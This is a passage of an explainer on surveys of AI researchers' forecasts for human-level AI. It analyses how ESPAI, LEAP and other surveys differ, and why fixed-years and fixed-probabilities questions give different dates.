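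Describing the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys as a number of years also makes it sound larger than it was. The averaged curve rises slowly around and beyond its 50% point, so a small change in probability moves the 50% date by many years. On the 2023 curve, the probability of HLMI rises from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, according to Adamczewski, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would be about 56% in 2060, the year the 2022 curve reached 50%. The real figure is probably higher, because such curves tend to rise faster near the middle than towards the end. Even so, the average researcher's probability of HLMI by 2060 may have risen by only about ten percentage points.

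The FAOL curve is even flatter, rising 40 points over the 79 years from 2037 to 2116. If it does not get steeper after that, the 2023 curve reaches at most 74% in 2164, the year the 2022 curve reached 50%. The 48-year drop in the 50% date therefore corresponds to a change of at most 24 points in the probability for 2164, and probably much less. The flatness of the curve also helps explain why the FAOL date could move by decades in both directions while the HLMI date stayed still.

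The possible causes of the change cannot be separated using the survey data. Researchers saw ChatGPT, GPT-4, the public letters and the press coverage within the same few months, and there was no comparison group that had seen only some of them. A researcher who revised her forecast after testing GPT-4 on problems from her own work had better grounds than one who revised hers because everybody else was talking about AI, but both would have moved the average. More responses would not solve this problem, because thousands of people can react to the same news and make the same mistake.

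The forecast time until machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by 14 years in about fourteen months, or about one year per month. This drop can't be extended as a trend, because at that rate the remaining 24 years would have run out by October 2025. It is better understood as a reaction to an unusual period.

### The 2024 round

The fourth round took place about fourteen months after the third. Todd (2026) dates it to December 2024 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and AI Impacts released them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

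The subtitle suggests earlier dates, but the announcement on the organisation's home page does not give the 10% or 50% dates for HLMI or FAOL, or specify which forecasts moved. It is also unclear which earlier expectations "sooner than we thought" refers to. The 2047 and 2116 dates are best labelled as 2023 results, since a newer survey exists. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents instead of 2,778, so its sampling error should be about a third larger if the organisers divided the questions among respondents in the same way.

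Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reports one forecast from the 2024 results. The median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2023, the averaged forecast for the same task was 27 years away, or 2050. If the two figures were calculated the same way, this forecast moved four years later, so not every forecast in the series has moved earlier.

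Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. If it holds up, the solution came 28 years before the median date researchers forecast and less than two years after they answered the survey.

### How old are the answers?

As of December 2026, the answers from the first round are ten years old, those from 2022 more than four, those from 2023 just over three, and those from 2024 two. Some forecasts are older than their publication dates suggest. Grace and colleagues published their journal article in October 2025, but its newest forecasts are from October 2023. The results AI Impacts released in 2026 describe what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

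The 2016 respondents answered before large language models became central to AI research. The 2022 respondents knew about such models, but their survey closed about four months before ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 respondents had seen GPT-4 but nothing from the three years since.

Even the newest survey answers predate a period of very fast progress. Todd writes that AI systems scored 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. By April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, which most forecasters on the LEAP panel had not expected until the end of the year. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

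AI has begun to speed up AI research as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, all of the post's contributors now expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The earliest of their previous forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This small group already expected rapid progress, so its new dates are a poor guide to what thousands of conference authors would say. But no ESPAI respondent could take METR's estimate into account.

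Because of these developments, a survey held today would probably produce earlier dates than the 2023 round, but past surveys provide no reliable way to calculate how much earlier. The HLMI date barely changed during the six years of progress before 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it has not arrived by then, the forecast will not have failed, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

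## What have other surveys of AI researchers found?

Three other groups surveyed AI researchers between 2016 and 2022, when AI Impacts ran no survey. Their respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching milestones close to human-level AI by dates ranging from 2043 to 2076. Two large surveys from 2024 and 2025 covered other topics, such as whether current methods can lead to AGI and what worries researchers most. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

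### Are researchers outside AGI more cautious?

Müller and Bostrom's pooled date of 2040 depended heavily on people who had attended conferences on AGI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that other experts would be more cautious. In January and February 2017, he put the same question to three new groups, keeping Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" definition. One group was AI experts who had published at the AAAI or IJCAI conferences. Another was non-experts who read the news site *The Conversation* and followed a link in an article about a computer program that had beaten top poker players.

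| Group | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Both groups of experts gave later 50% dates than any of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, whose dates ran from 2040 to 2050. This supports Walsh's suspicion, but the questionnaire may explain part of the difference. His respondents had just marked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, and this may have reminded them how varied human work is. They also had to pick from a short list of dates: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never".

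Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the listed dates. The four-year gap between the AI and robotics experts means little because it falls within the 25-year interval between two listed dates, 2050 and 2075. The experts' 90% dates are even less reliable because they fall after 2100, the latest year listed, and so depend on an assumption about how late "after 2100" is.

The non-experts expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the experts. They also marked more occupations as at risk, an average of 36.5 out of 70, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29 for the robotics experts. However, the non-experts were not typical members of the public. Most had a degree, and all had come to the survey from an article about a striking success for AI.

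Walsh also describes a March 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, who asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when "superintelligence" would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Few of these senior researchers expected superintelligence before 2041, but the poll can't provide a median date because "more than 25 years" has no upper limit.

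Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, compared people interested in AGI with other researchers more directly. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen people at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague that included the annual AGI meeting. They received 119 complete answers from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. The Prague group gave earlier dates and narrower ranges, and the difference was statistically significant for every milestone. Both groups answered the same questions within weeks of each other, so neither wording nor timing can explain the difference.

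### The last tenth of human work

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how much of human work AI could do at different times, whereas most surveys ask when machines will be able to do everything, or nearly everything. They defined "human tasks" as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. AI might be able to do half of a lawyer's tasks, for example, without being able to replace the lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

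Respondents then forecast when AI would do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical human. For 90% and 99%, they also forecast when a single, broadly capable system could do all of those tasks, rather than a collection of specialised systems. The table gives the median answers in years from 2018.

| Share of human tasks | Type of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
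| 50% | Many systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Many systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Many systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Respondents gave a 50% chance that many AI systems working together could do 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. They therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90% from the time of the survey. Fifteen of the 164 gave answers implying that AI would never reach 99%, and six gave answers implying the same for 90% with many systems. A definition that requires machines to do "every" task, like the ESPAI's, is stricter than the 99% milestone.

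Requiring one system to do all the work mattered less. It added 7.5 years to the median for 90% of tasks and nothing for 99%, although people's tendency to answer in round numbers such as 50 could hide a small difference.

The answers are not fully consistent. If AI can do 40% of tasks after five years and 60% after ten, it should reach half of them after about seven and a half years. Yet the median respondent thought it would take ten years for AI to have a 50% chance of reaching half. The forecast of 60% by 2028 will also be hard to check, because respondents had no list of human tasks to count.

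### Forecasts between 2016 and 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a survey from autumn 2019, between the ESPAI's first two rounds. The survey was sent to all 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018. Of the 524 who responded, 289 gave usable forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence".

Zhang and colleagues' definition requires that machines together be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. They took the tasks from O*NET, a large database of the work involved in existing occupations, so the 90% is a share of a specific list. Unlike the ESPAI, they did not require that machines also be cheaper.

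The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the 2016 result with their own method of combining answers and got 2058 instead of the published 2061. The difference between 2058 and 2060 was not statistically significant, so their survey shows no sign of a large swing between the ESPAI's first two rounds.

Oddly, the date stayed the same even though the definition had become easier to meet. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, respondents expected AI to reach 99% of tasks 25 years after it reached 90%. Walsh's AI experts had also given 2061, for machines that could do only most professions as well as a typical human. Researchers had thus given dates of 2060 or 2061 for three quite different definitions.

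One explanation for the match is that respondents who see only one definition answer for human-level AI in general, and pay attention to the exact threshold only when they see another definition beside it, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents did. This can't fully explain the match, because ESPAI respondents also see only one definition, and those who see FAOL give much later dates than those who see HLMI. The match could also be a coincidence produced by different samples and methods of calculation.

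Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Unlike the ESPAI's own rounds, this panel followed the same individuals. Of the 352, 84 replied, and 49 gave HLMI forecasts that could be matched with their earlier ones. These 49 got the original ESPAI definition and the same form of question as before. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 one.

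With only 49 people, this change was not statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two forms of question separately, they got p = 0.03 for people who had answered fixed-years questions and p = 0.86 for those who had answered fixed-probabilities questions. If nobody's views had changed, two tests would produce at least one value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time. The panel is therefore weak evidence that researchers came to expect later dates, though it counts against a large hidden shift towards earlier ones.

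Forecasts for narrower tasks seemed to move the other way. Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 tasks. The date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, even though the new question required someone to have achieved the task publicly and the old one required only that it be feasible. But Zhang and colleagues had also changed the years in the fixed-years version from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead to 1, 5 and 10. The nearer years may have drawn respondents towards earlier dates. The change could also help explain why forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks moved later in the 2022 ESPAI, which kept the original years.

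In the 2019 data, the dates a person predicted for these tasks did not correlate with the date they predicted for human-level AI. Someone who expected an AI bestseller soon, for example, was no more likely than anyone else to expect human-level AI soon. An early success on one of the tasks is therefore little evidence of what researchers will predict for human-level AI.

### Why a question about methods doesn't give a date

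In March 2025, a presidential panel of the AAAI published a survey of 475 respondents. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, so the result doesn't show that most researchers expect AGI to be far away.

AGI could arrive by scaling current approaches or by some other route, so for any year t,

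P(AGI by t) = P(AGI by t through scaling) + P(AGI by t through another route).

The 76% figure is compatible with both early and late dates for AGI. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that scaling will produce AGI by 2040, and another 40% chance that new methods will. She would probably call success through scaling unlikely, yet her 50% date for AGI is 2040. A colleague might think that scaling will work but that building enough computers will take until 2080. He would call success through scaling likely, even though his date is four decades later than hers.

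The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. If engineers add a new training method to an existing type of model, some researchers will call the result a scaled-up version of the old approach and others will call it a new one.

The AAAI panel also found that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This result reflects what researchers want the field to do and doesn't indicate when they expect AGI.

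### A survey that avoided prediction

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, chose to ask about attitudes to AI instead of when human-level AI will arrive. They drew their sample from people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024, including researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. They invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They describe it as the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

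About 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and job losses in 7.1%. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

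O'Donovan and colleagues object to the ESPAI because it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking experts for probabilities hides the variety and uncertainty normal in science. They value researchers' views as a guide to how people close to the technology see its risks, not as predictions, as they explain in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

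The objection applies more to how people report the ESPAI than to its questions. A headline date of 2047 hides disagreement, but the individual forecasts behind it show how uncertain each person is and how much people disagree. An open question about worries reveals concerns that a list of milestones would miss, but not when respondents expect human-level AI.

The 3% figure is also consistent with the ESPAI's results on extinction. Someone could give human extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she already sees it happening.

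### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The most recent of these surveys to give a date for AGI is the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Ability:** In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
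- **Cost:** Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the published results describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of ability, but the institute presents the two conditions as its definition.

Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

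These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. A person who held the median views would put it at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 if it rises steadily. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

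The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. If a panelist expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will need three years to be convinced, she should answer 2048. Relying on the panel's agreement provides a clear way to settle the question, but the date is for recognition of AGI, which may come later than AGI itself.

LEAP's "experts" are a broader group than the published AI researchers in the ESPAI. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If the eighth wave had a similar mix, more than half of its experts were economists or think-tank staff. They may know more than AI researchers about how technology spreads through an economy, but quoting 2050 as a date from AI researchers alone would be misleading.

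The panel also makes it possible to check whether the same people change their minds, with a larger sample than Zhang and colleagues' 49 respondents. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The increases are modest, but they can't come from new people joining the sample.

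The next two waves did not change the AGI forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, held in May and June, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, held in June and July. For many of the questions, panelists had to assume slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 and predict the consequences. A forecast that assumes rapid progress doesn't show how likely the panelist thinks rapid progress is.

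### Which dates can be compared?

The table lists the main 50% dates from these surveys.

| Survey | Year of answers | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, AI experts | 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, many systems together | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, many systems together | 2068 |
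| Zhang and colleagues, new sample | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, panel | 2019 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2076 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI for non-physical work exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Comparisons are safest between answers from the same survey. The same people gave both of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' dates, so the difference between the dates shows how much the last few tasks affect the forecasts. Walsh asked experts and non-experts the same question at the same time, so the gap between their answers reflects who they were and how he recruited them.

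Comparisons over time are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues' panel allows the closest comparison because the people and the wording stayed the same, but it was too small to be conclusive. Their new sample can also be compared with the 2016 respondents if both dates come from the same calculation (2058 and 2060), though the definition changed between the two surveys. The 16-year gap between the new sample's forecast and the panel's doesn't measure a change of opinion, because the two groups answered about different milestones.

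LEAP's 2050 and the ESPAI's 2047 aren't comparable because the surveys define their milestones differently, so the gap doesn't show that experts moved their forecasts three years later between 2023 and 2026. LEAP leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, which should make its milestone easier to reach. It also requires better performance than most professionals and agreement among the panelists, which should make the milestone harder to reach. Nobody has measured how many years each difference adds to or subtracts from the forecasts.

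A shared definition would remove only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across LEAP's questions in general, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, even though they are all forecasting the same outcome on each question. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

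## Why do questions about years and questions about probabilities give different dates?

In the 2023 ESPAI, half of the researchers who forecast HLMI named years for given probabilities, and their median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years. The other half gave probabilities for given years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Both halves read the same definition in the same fortnight, so the 20-year difference came from the form of the question.

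### The contradiction in the 2023 answers

Adamczewski tabulated the answers as respondents typed them, before any curve fitting. The lowest 15% of answers are at or below the 15th percentile, and the highest 15% are at or above the 85th.

| Form | Question about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
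| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The clearest comparison is at 20 years, where the medians are 50% in one form and 30% in the other. For 10 and 40 years, a straight line between neighbouring medians gives a rough figure for the fixed-probabilities group:

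- Within 10 years: 10% + (5/15 × 40%) ≈ 23%, against 10% from the fixed-years group.
- Within 40 years: 50% + (20/30 × 40%) ≈ 77%, against 50% from the fixed-years group.

The gap between the two groups grows from about 13 percentage points at 10 years to 27 at 40. The fixed-years group puts a 10% chance at 10 years instead of 5 and a 50% chance at 40 years instead of 20, twice as far away in both cases.

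The medians in the table may come from different people, but averaging whole curves gives the same ratio. Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but smaller than the disagreement within each group, where the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance range from 7 to 50 years.

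Forecasts for a single job show the same pattern. In the 2023 survey, half of the fixed-years group gave at least a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group named 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, but more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group named an earlier year for a 90% chance. The form of the question shifted nearly the whole range of answers, not just a few extreme ones.

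### What random assignment can establish

The survey software assigned the two forms of the question at random, so differences between the people who got each form can't explain a gap this large.

Random assignment keeps the two groups comparable only if the organisers discard similar numbers of answers from each. People have more ways to make a mistake on the fixed-years form, because they have to enter three probabilities that don't decrease from earlier to later years. But 875 usable HLMI forecasts remained in the fixed-probabilities group and 837 in the fixed-years group, so the numbers discarded can't have differed much.

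The experiment shows that the form of the question affects the answers, but not which part of the form is responsible. The forms differ in the numbers respondents see, the numbers they have to produce, and whether the question seems to assume that HLMI will arrive. Separating these effects would require more groups of respondents, such as one asked for probabilities for 20, 50 and 100 years.

### How regular is the effect?

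AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians from the first round for both forms of the question. In some cases, the fixed-probabilities group's median date matched a date in the fixed-years question, so the answers can be compared directly. If the form made no difference, the last two columns of this table would match.

| Milestone (2016) | Years ahead | Chance in the fixed-probabilities form | Chance in the fixed-years form |
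|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The fixed-years form gives the lower probability in every row. The two forms sometimes give the same result at other dates. For example, both groups gave truck driving a 50% chance of becoming automatable within ten years.

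The results for the 32 narrower tasks from 2016 are slightly less uniform. For 28 of them, the fixed-years medians imply later dates at some points on the curve and earlier dates at none. For two tasks, assembling LEGO and imitating a particular singer, they imply later dates at some points and earlier dates at others. For the other two, transcribing speech in a noisy place and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document, they imply earlier dates. For example, the fixed-years group gave speech transcription a 65% chance within ten years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave it 50%.

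These exceptions could easily be due to chance. The survey's 352 respondents each saw four tasks, so a task received about 44 forecasts, or 22 for each form of the question. With so few people, it would be surprising if every task had followed the pattern.

AI Impacts had also tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and found the same difference for most of the milestones, so the effect isn't peculiar to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues report later dates from the fixed-years form in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For HLMI, the gap was the same size in 2023 as in 2016. In both rounds, the fixed-years group gave a 30% chance by the date at which the fixed-probabilities group gave 50%, although that date was 40 years away in 2016 and 20 years away in 2023.

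### An experiment on facts that people could check

Psychologists had found a similar effect long before the AI surveys. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each quantity, one group named a value they thought had a 10% chance of exceeding the true figure and another they thought had a 90% chance. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each exceeded the true figure.

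If the form of the question made no difference, the second group's median odds should have been 9 to 1. They were 3 to 1, which corresponds to 75% instead of 90%, or 25% instead of 10%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number that comes readily to mind and adjust it too little. People asked for a value start from their best guess, while people asked for a probability may start from even odds or from the value in the question.

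Because the quantities had known answers, the experiment could also test accuracy, and both groups did badly. Events that the first group had treated as 10% likely were true 24% of the time, so their ranges were too narrow. The second group made the opposite mistake, giving an average probability of 34% to events that were true 26% of the time, so their probabilities were too close to 50%.

The HLMI answers partly fit this account. The fixed-years group's forecast is flatter, taking 30 years to rise from a 10% to a 50% chance, compared with 15 years for the fixed-probabilities group. A pull towards even odds would also explain why, in the 2016 survey, the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance for surgeons where the fixed-probabilities form gave 90%.

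But a pull towards the middle should raise low probabilities as well as reduce high ones. For HLMI within 10 years, the fixed-probabilities answers imply about 23%, so the fixed-years answers should have been higher than that, but they were 10%. The 2016 forecast for AI researchers is even harder to explain this way, because the fixed-probabilities group already gave a 50% chance at 50 years and the fixed-years group gave only 10%.

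### Which other explanations fit the answers?

Fixed-years answers evidently skew towards zero for milestones that seem remote. This may be because "how many years until" implies that the milestone will arrive, while "how likely" leaves that open. Consider a researcher who thinks that HLMI has a 60% chance of ever being built. In the fixed-years form, she can keep all her answers below 60%. In the fixed-probabilities form, no year matches her beliefs when she is asked about a 90% chance, so she has to write "never" or invent a date.

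This would account for the low probabilities that people give to HLMI and FAOL, but it is a poor explanation for tasks that almost everyone expects AI to master. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker within five and a half years. The fixed-years group gave it a 70% chance within ten years. Few of them probably doubted that such a machine would ever exist, so a pull towards 50% is more plausible here. Doubt about remote milestones and caution about likely ones could together make the fixed-years question give later dates for nearly every milestone. However, a combined explanation can fit almost any pattern, and its two parts can't be tested separately with the survey data.

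The dates in the question might also act as anchors. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that the organisers think this range is sensible and fit her forecast to it. That would make forecasts later for easy tasks and earlier for hard ones. The poker forecasts were later, as anchoring would predict, but those for the hardest milestones were not earlier. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of FAOL 90 years away, so anchoring should have made the fixed-years group's forecast earlier than that, but it was even later. The choice of dates may have some influence, as the earlier task forecasts in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey suggest, but it can't be the main cause of the effect.

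A reluctance to write down distant years doesn't seem to explain the difference. A researcher who thinks a 90% chance of HLMI is 300 years away might type 100 because 300 looks absurd, and the fixed-years form would avoid that problem. But the two forms also disagree about the near future. Their medians for a 10% chance of HLMI are 5 and 10 years, and nobody would be embarrassed to write 10. Some respondents were also willing to name remote dates, since at least 15% of the 2023 answers for a 90% chance of FAOL were 500 years or more.

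Some respondents may have read the fixed-years question too quickly and given the chance that HLMI arrives in each interval, instead of the chance that it exists by each date. A respondent who sees a 10% chance of arrival in the first decade, 30% in the second and 40% over the next two decades should answer 10%, 40% and 80%. If she answers 10%, 30% and 40%, her forecast will look much later than it is.

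At least a few people seem to have given the chance for each period between dates instead of the chance by each date. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded falling probabilities from about 200 participants. They also discarded fixed-years answers that added up to 100% from anyone who had given falling probabilities at least once, because that total suggested an attempt to divide 100% among the dates. They could not detect misreadings in which the numbers happened to rise. This mistake affects only the later dates, because the chance "by" year 10 is the same as the chance "in" the first ten years. The two forms of the question already give different results at 10 years, so misreading can explain only part of the gap.

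Rounding is widespread but is a weak explanation for the gap. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks, including composing a hit song, explaining a computer's moves in a game and winning a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot. Researchers are unlikely to have weighed such different problems and found them equally hard. They seem to have used "ten years" as a standard answer for things that looked possible but not imminent. Rounding hides differences of a few years, but it should make some dates earlier and others later. It would make one form of the question give consistently later dates only if people rounded years down or probabilities down.

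How people enter a probability can matter far more when the probability is tiny. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave ordinary percentages. Asking for a percentage may encourage people to choose whole numbers from 0 to 100.

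That result is a poor guide to the HLMI questions, where most answers are well above 1%. Grace also notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that the much lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. If rounding to whole numbers did distort the fixed-years answers, it would probably make them too high, because someone who believed 0.1% might type 1%. That would make the dates earlier and narrow the gap between the two forms.

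### Why averaging does not correct the answers

The published HLMI date of 2047 comes from both groups together. If F_p is the average curve from the fixed-probabilities group and F_y the average curve from the fixed-years group, the combined forecast is

F(t) = w·F_p(t) + (1 − w)·F_y(t).

The weight w is about one half, because the groups are almost equal in size. With w = 1, the 50% date would be 2040, and with w = 0 it would be 2057. Weights between 0 and 1 can give any date in between.

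Grace and colleagues weight the two forms equally because they do not claim to know which is more accurate. That is reasonable, but averaging removes a bias only if the two groups err in opposite directions by similar amounts. The combined date of 2047 is ten years too early if the fixed-years answers reflect what researchers really think, and seven years too late if the fixed-probabilities answers do. If both forms produce dates that are too late, any weighted average of them will also be too late.

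Some evidence from outside these surveys favours asking about fixed years. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found in an experiment that judging the probability of fixed values gave slightly more accurate and consistent results than naming values for fixed probabilities. The advantage was small and may not carry over to a technology that could be decades away, so it would be a weak reason to replace 2047 with 2057.

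Another possible explanation is that many researchers have no settled forecast. Adamczewski acknowledges that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He still favours combining the answers because people need a usable result, but he wants the separate figures to be available too. Grace and colleagues conclude more broadly that if small changes in a question can shift the answers this much, even the average answer to any one version may be a poor guide to the future.

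The convention does have a practical advantage in that a change in the mix of question forms can't create a false trend, as long as each round divides respondents equally between the same two forms. For comparisons with the older fixed-probabilities polls, the closest match from 2016 is the raw median of 2057 rather than the combined date of 2061. For 2023 it is 2043, four years earlier than the published date.

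### How could a survey ask better?

A better survey would show respondents the curve their answers imply, so they could correct anything they did not mean. Suppose a researcher enters 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI. The software could draw her curve and show that it implies a roughly 77% chance within 40 years. If that seems too high to her, she could move the points until both the dates and the probabilities look right.

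The survey could also ask the question in both forms before showing the curve. A researcher might say that the chance will reach 50% in 20 years, then put the chance within 20 years at 30%. She would see the two answers side by side and decide which to change. If most people kept their probabilities and changed their dates, that would suggest the fixed-years form better represents their considered views.

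With this method, people may make their second answer agree with their first, so the software should choose at random which form of the question comes first. If the groups that saw different forms first still gave different dates after revising their answers, the order of the questions would be affecting their views. Asking at the start whether HLMI will ever arrive would also help, because people could express doubt about that before naming any dates.

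Asking twice takes longer and could confuse people, but the organisers could limit the longer version to HLMI and give it to a random subset of respondents. Everyone else would answer the existing questions, which would keep the new round comparable with earlier ones. The revised dates and probabilities would be more consistent with each other, but not necessarily more accurate.

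## Why is automating every job dated decades after automating every task?

In the 2023 survey, asking about "all occupations" instead of "every task" moved the date by 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. Changing the form of the question moved the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years. The gap between tasks and occupations was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so chance can't explain it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. Machines that can do every task can apparently do every job, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than HLMI.

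### Does doing every task mean doing every job?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to occupations, and requires that for each one "machines could be built to carry out the task."

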